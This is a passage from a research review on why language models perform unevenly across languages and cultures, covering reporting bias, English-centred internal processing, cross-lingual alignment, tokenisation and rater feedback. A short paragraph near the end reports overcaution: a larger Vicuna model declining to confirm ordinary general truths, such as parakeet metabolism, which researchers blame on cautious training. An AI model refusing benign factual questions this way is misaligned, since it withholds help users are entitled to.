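GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 and was more consistent across languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in English but did badly in Italian. There is plenty of Italian text on the web, so the cause is more likely to be how Google trained the model than a lack of Italian writing. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

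Almeida and colleagues found that as models got larger, differences between languages shrank in some model families and grew in others. The limits of the scoring scale explain part of this pattern. The smallest Qwen2.5 model failed nearly everything, so it scored between 0.08 and 0.12 in every language. The largest scored between 0.25 and 0.48, which leaves more room for languages to differ. Differences shrank in the families whose largest models did well in all six languages. The gap between languages can therefore widen before it narrows as models improve, although it won't necessarily narrow.

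These tests cover cultural facts and practical tasks in well-resourced languages. In Beibitkhan's tests, models trained mainly on English performed only slightly worse in Kazakh and Mongolian, for which much less text is available. None of these comparisons included people's results on the same items, so they measure gaps between languages, not the gap between models and people.

### When groups need different measures

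Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, dispute the assumption behind all these trends that one measure of quality suits everyone. They argue that a test score reflects the people whose data and judgements went into the test, and that a larger dataset is likely to include more communities. Those communities may want different things from a model, and some of their standards may be incompatible. The risk that a single score will misrepresent some communities therefore grows as a dataset covers more of them.

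Diaz and Madaio argue that groups may disagree about what counts as a good answer. This goes further than the familiar complaint that a model is less accurate for some groups, which takes the correct answers as given.

For example, suppose communities A and B agree on the sentiment of 80 out of 100 posts and give opposite labels to the other 20, and a test uses A's labels as the gold labels. A small model gets 76 of the 80 shared posts right and gives A's answer to half of the disputed ones, so it scores 86 by either community's labels. A larger model does equally well on the shared posts but gives A's answer to 19 of the disputed ones. Its published score rises to 95, while its score by B's labels falls to 77. A scaling law fitted to the published scores would show steady progress even though the larger model is worse at predicting B's labels.

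Diaz and Madaio present an argument rather than an experiment, so how often this happens is an open question. Their argument is also weaker for scaling-law studies, because researchers usually keep the test fixed while they add training data, so the number of communities in the test doesn't grow. It applies better to products, which reach more communities as they gain users, while the developer may keep using the same test.

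The conflict is also easier to avoid in sentiment classification than in tasks where everyone must accept the same decision, because a model can give each community its own answer.

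## Causes that more text may leave in place

El Assadi and colleagues did not explain why a gap might remain once a model had enough text. Other researchers have proposed several causes, including knowledge that nobody writes down and the way programs split words into pieces. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from tasks other than judging similarity and sentiment.

### Knowledge that people leave unwritten

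People seldom write what their readers already know, so text gives a distorted picture of the world. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples: writers rarely mention that grass is green, and the news covers plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

More text of the same kind does not correct the bias. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 brides in a region wear red and 50 wear white, and local writers mention the colour for 2% of the red dresses and 60% of the white ones. The text then contains 19 mentions of red and 30 of white. Ten times as much text contains 190 and 300, so a model that relied on these counts would still predict white more often.

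*The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested this with the colours of objects. The researchers asked people for the right answers, because an answer key taken from text would have had the same bias. By most measures, colour counts from text matched people's answers less well for objects with one usual colour than for objects that come in several. This result is consistent with writers leaving out colours that everyone knows.

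Models can do more than count words. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), small models were no better than word counts at naming typical colours, but large models scored almost twice as high as small ones. Rare events may be harder for models to judge. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) describes an experiment by Shwartz and Choi in which models judged common but unmentioned events better than older methods did, yet overestimated the likelihood of very rare events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones because people write so much about the unlikely ones. It also notes that the problem is not unique to machines, since blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor colour information in what sighted people say.

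Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, apply the argument to culture. Common sense often goes unspoken, and some of it holds only within a community. For example, wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. Similarly, the writer of the Arabic post about not seeing the crescent moon had no reason to explain why this was disappointing.

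However, outsiders often write down what locals leave out. A guidebook for foreigners may explain the red dress even if no Chinese novelist does. A good test would ask local people which facts they would never write down, then check whether models miss those facts most often. Shen and colleagues did not sort their questions this way. The nearest evidence comes from the regional Chinese test, where two larger models did better than a smaller one on local words but not on unstated social knowledge.

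### Asking in English or in the local language

Shen and colleagues asked eight models from 2023 about everyday facts in five countries, such as which side of a car the driver sits on. They asked each question in English and, for every country except the United States, also in a local language, using machine translation. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered correctly.

| Country | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
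|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | – |
| China | 85% | 89% (Chinese) |
| India | 81% | 70% (Hindi) |
| Iran | 44% | 51% (Farsi) |
| Kenya | 53% | 45% (Swahili) |

Across the eight models, scores were better in English in 26 of 32 comparisons. Weak language skills probably explain much of this. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 78% of the questions about the United States when asked in English but only 38% when asked in Hindi, so it evidently had knowledge that it could not use in Hindi.

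The local language often helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a different task, guessing which country a sentence described. GPT-3.5's score for Iran rose from 53% in English to 76% in Farsi. But the models may have guessed the country from the language itself. Shen and colleagues also asked where, among the five countries, statements such as "Accidents can happen to anyone" were most likely to be true. GPT-3.5 chose Iran 19% of the time in English and 71% in Farsi.

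Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate language skill from cultural knowledge. They gave about 80 models two sets of multiple-choice questions, one general and one about local culture, in English and in each of 13 other languages. They estimated each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b from the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

with a separate θ for each language and type of question. The general questions show how much ability a model loses by working in the local language. Subtracting that loss from the result on cultural questions leaves the advantage that the local language gives in reaching cultural knowledge. In the table, a negative number means that models did better in English.

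| Languages, from fewest resources to most | General questions | Cultural questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

With a gap as large as −1.22, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in Telugu would have a 77% chance in English. Yet the difference in the last column is positive in every group, and it was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language. For most languages, four recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English. The English advantage of 2024 therefore seems to be fading in the best models.

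Translation may explain part of the difference. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes each translated question 0.4 harder on the ability scale, enough to lower the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 50%, it adds 0.8 to the difference. That would account for the whole difference in every group except Telugu and Nepali. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, so a penalty that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible. Models may also remember published exam questions in their original language, which would have the same effect.

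Models developed in China had an advantage of 1.44 in Chinese, while other models averaged 0.74. Both groups answered the same questions, so translation cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to regional training. The loss from working in the local language was smaller in languages with more resources (a correlation of 0.84), so more text would probably reduce that loss.

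In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) provide more direct evidence that training on text in a language gives models cultural knowledge. They estimated how much computation had been spent training each model on Japanese text from the mix of languages the model produced when it wrote freely. Scores on three tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of this estimate, which explained 57% of the variation in scores. Further training on Japanese raised the average score of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43 to 70. Sarashina2.2, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of Japanese text, scored 67, compared with 54 for a Qwen2.5 model about ten times its size.

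Scores for mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese instead rose with total computation, whatever the language of the training text. Takase and Honda point out that developers who care only about such tests have little reason to add Japanese text. A gap in cultural knowledge can therefore persist while models improve, because the added text is in other languages. But the Japanese tests use quiz and exam questions, whose answers someone has already written down, so they do not show whether text can supply knowledge that people leave unwritten.

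### English inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token, and a final step turns the last vector into a probability for each possible next token. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used a method called the logit lens, which applies that final step to vectors from the middle layers, to see which word each vector was closest to.

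Researchers tested Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. When it translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers pointed to the English word "flower" before the last layers produced the Chinese one. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English then dominated until about layer 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

The logit lens could not read most of what the middle vectors contained, because that content had no bearing on the next token, so Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that the model translates everything into English. They think it works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Jung and colleagues used model vectors to find Korean emotion words without an English equivalent, which fits this view, since a model that worked only with English words would have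 lost what sets those words apart.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the mix of languages in training. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) measured how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in a model's inner layers before the model produced the word in another language. For Mandarin, this happened with 71% of words in Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training of the four models tested, and 41% in Aya 23, which had the most. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model trained mainly on Chinese leaned towards Chinese in its middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training mix, did not clearly lean towards either language.

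In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that models are moving beyond English. They switched off neurons, here meaning single rows or columns of a model's parameters, in 20 models to find those that mattered in all six tested languages. Within a model series, newer generations had more of these shared neurons relative to those that mattered only in particular languages, and the ratio rose with multilingual ability (an average correlation of 0.92). But a shared neuron could still encode a distinction that English speakers make and others do not. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models solving mathematics problems in 11 languages still followed internal steps that broadly matched those for English.

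In two experiments on sentiment, Wu and colleagues added the difference between Llama 3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" to the model's inner vectors while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. Adding this difference made the continuations more positive, and subtracting it made them more negative. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese counterparts, so Llama 3 seems to handle sentiment similarly in all three languages.

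The method works less well in languages with little text. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) used long lists of positive and negative words instead of one pair. One version used only English words, and the other used words from 11 languages. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and was in the right language. The table shows the success rates for Gemma 3.

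| Language of the text | English words | Words from 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Chinese | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Icelandic | 62.3% | 66.8% |
| Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Javanese | 37.8% | 37.9% |

The mixed list did better in 14 of the 21 pairings of three models with the seven languages with fewer resources. But its gains of 4 to 6 points in Icelandic, Basque and Hausa are small compared with the 40-point gap between English and Hausa. Most of that gap must have another cause, such as the model's weaker command of Hausa.

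The experiment also provides little evidence about culture. The word lists came from ratings of English words. A program translated the words, and nobody asked speakers of the other languages whether they found the translations positive. Laurent and colleagues warn that their method could impose an English standard of sentiment on other languages. A word that is polite in English but whose translation is cold in Javanese would count as positive in both. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment of the results and may have favoured the same standard.

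### Similar vectors, different scores

A language model can give a text and its translation similar vectors without doing equally well in both languages. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) found this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. In the model's middle layers, phrases in most of nine languages had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their English originals. Yet on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four answers, the model scored 53.7% in English and 26.3% in Malayalam, which is close to guessing.

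The contrast is weaker than it looks. The two languages with the lowest scores, Malayalam and Marathi, were also the only two with cosines below 0.8. A high cosine may not mean much either, because unrelated sentences can have similar vectors. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, but Sin and colleagues report cosines without this correction.

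A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's vector down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. In one study that used this method, features were up to 26% less active in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. The gap was largest in the model's early layers. Some of it may come from the test material, because a program had translated short English fragments into the other languages, probably less accurately for languages such as Marathi.

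The team tested whether weak activity caused the low scores by training the model to respond to other languages more as it did to English. Activity in Malayalam rose by 88% in the layer they examined most closely, but the science score rose by only 1.4 points. Low activity is therefore more likely a symptom of the model's poor Malayalam than its main cause.

### Training that pulls translations together

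Developers sometimes train a model to treat a text and its translations alike, so that knowledge learned in one language is available in others. This is called cross-lingual alignment. It helps with questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water. It can cause errors when the answer depends on the country. For example, someone who asks in Greek for the emergency number probably doesn't want 911, the American one.

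Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested four alignment methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. On average, all four methods raised scores on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered scores on everyday customs, a loss the researchers call cultural erasure. One method that taught the model to prefer answers in the language of the question gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on customs.

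Han and colleagues' remedy adds two vectors while the model is running. One moves the middle layers towards English, which helps with general knowledge. The other, added in a deeper layer, is the average difference between the model's vectors for questions that name a country and for the same questions without it. Together, the two vectors improved both scores. The models with the strongest alignment responded least, and none of the aligned models returned to the original model's lower rate of choosing American or British answers. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment mostly suppresses cultural knowledge but permanently removes some of it.

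Their test may exaggerate the practical loss. They removed the country from each question, so the model had to infer it from the language, and they counted only answers from Spain as correct for Spanish. A model that gave a Mexican answer would lose a point even if it could still answer correctly about Spain. Naming the country in the question might recover much of the loss without changing the model.

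Alignment could matter more for similarity because embedding models compare texts only by their vectors. If a model gave every word the same vector as its translation, each pair of words would have the same cosine in both languages. But in *Multi-SimLex*, Mandarin and Kiswahili speakers' ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63. A perfectly aligned model that ranked every pair as Mandarin speakers did would therefore score 1 in Mandarin and only 0.63 in Kiswahili. More translated text would not help, because training on it would still push the vectors of translations together. Ratings from Kiswahili speakers could help if the developer let those vectors differ. The problem is probably smaller for whole sentences than for single words, since context usually shows whether the Spanish word *banco* means a bank or a bench.

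### How tokenisers divide text

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common words in a language that is well represented in the sample become single tokens, while other words stay in pieces. Laurent and colleagues note that even in English, Qwen3's tokeniser splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence".

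The words in Wendler and colleagues' experiment show how costs differ between languages. They chose Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and whose English translations were too. They then translated the words into French, German and Russian. If every word that is not a single token takes at least two, 100 words from each list cost at least this much:

| Language | Words that are single tokens | Minimum tokens for 100 words |
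|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100 |
| French | 55% | 55 + 2 × 45 = 145 |
| German | 43% | 43 + 2 × 57 = 157 |
| Russian | 13% | 13 + 2 × 87 = 187 |

The comparison favours English, because the team selected words that were short in English and dropped those that began with the same token in the other language. But token counts can be far higher than these minimums. When a vocabulary lacks a character, many tokenisers split it into the bytes that computers use to store it. Malayalam's name in its own script has six characters of three bytes each, so it can take up to 18 tokens.

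When a language needs more tokens for the same text, less of it fits into a model's input, and a training budget counted in tokens covers fewer sentences. It is much less clear whether needing more tokens also causes mistakes. Wendler and colleagues found that the detour through English seemed shorter for words with their own tokens, but they did not link this to accuracy. Da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive relation between how finely a tokeniser splits a language and how much worse models understand articles in it.

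More training text cannot change how words are split into pieces, since developers normally fix the vocabulary before they train the model. It can still help a model learn what the pieces mean together. A developer who wants shorter sequences in Malayalam has to build a vocabulary with more Malayalam in it, which takes little compute compared with training the model but is hard to do after training.

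### Feedback from raters

After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If most raters live in a few countries, the model could learn their idea of a friendly reply or an offensive remark and apply it everywhere. More text would not correct this, because the preference training comes later and may override what the model learned from the text.

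The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Han and colleagues' models became more likely during training to choose American or British answers to questions in other languages. The training used about 6,000 English questions and answers, which Google Translate had put into the six languages, and no raters' opinions. Each question therefore had the same answer in every language, which is enough to teach a model to ignore where the user might live. Preferences collected mainly from Americans could have a similar effect, but the experiment does not measure it.

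Later training can also lower a score without removing any knowledge. Shen and colleagues asked models to confirm general truths about nature and daily life. For the United States, the smaller version of the Vicuna model confirmed 99% of them and the larger version 69%. In one case, the larger version declined to generalise about parakeets' metabolism because metabolism varies by species. The researchers blame cautious training. Similar caution could make a model call a mildly negative review "neutral", and a tester might mistake this for a failure to understand the reviewer's culture.

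Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the preferences of raters from different countries, then comparing the copies' sentiment labels on the same texts. If the copy trained on Indian raters' preferences matched Indian readers better and American readers worse, the raters' origin would be the likely cause. The comparison would need several readers from each country.

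### Which causes have evidence from sentiment or similarity

English-centred processing is the only one of these causes with experimental evidence from similarity or sentiment tasks, and those experiments tested how models write positive or negative text, not how they classify it. The case for the other causes depends on results from other tasks.

| Proposed cause | Evidence from sentiment or similarity | Evidence from other tasks | What might remove it |
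|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge | Isolated examples | Typical colours, plausibility of events | Explanations for outsiders, labelled examples, perhaps images |
| English-centred processing | English words steer sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, but less well in Hausa and Javanese | Word prediction, translation, mathematics | A more balanced mix of languages |
| Alignment between languages | None, though people's similarity ratings differ between languages | Questions about customs | Different training goals, or naming the country |
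| Tokenisation | None | Word prediction, reading comprehension, with no clear link to errors | A new vocabulary |
| Feedback from a few countries | None | More American and British answers after training on translated English | Raters from more countries |

Even the experiments on English-centred processing do not show that it makes a model misread texts. A model could represent a Hausa tweet in a form close to English and still label it as Hausa speakers do. To show that the processing causes misreadings, researchers would need to find texts that Hausa and English speakers label differently, then check whether the model gives the English speakers' label more often when its inner layers represent the text in a form closer to English.
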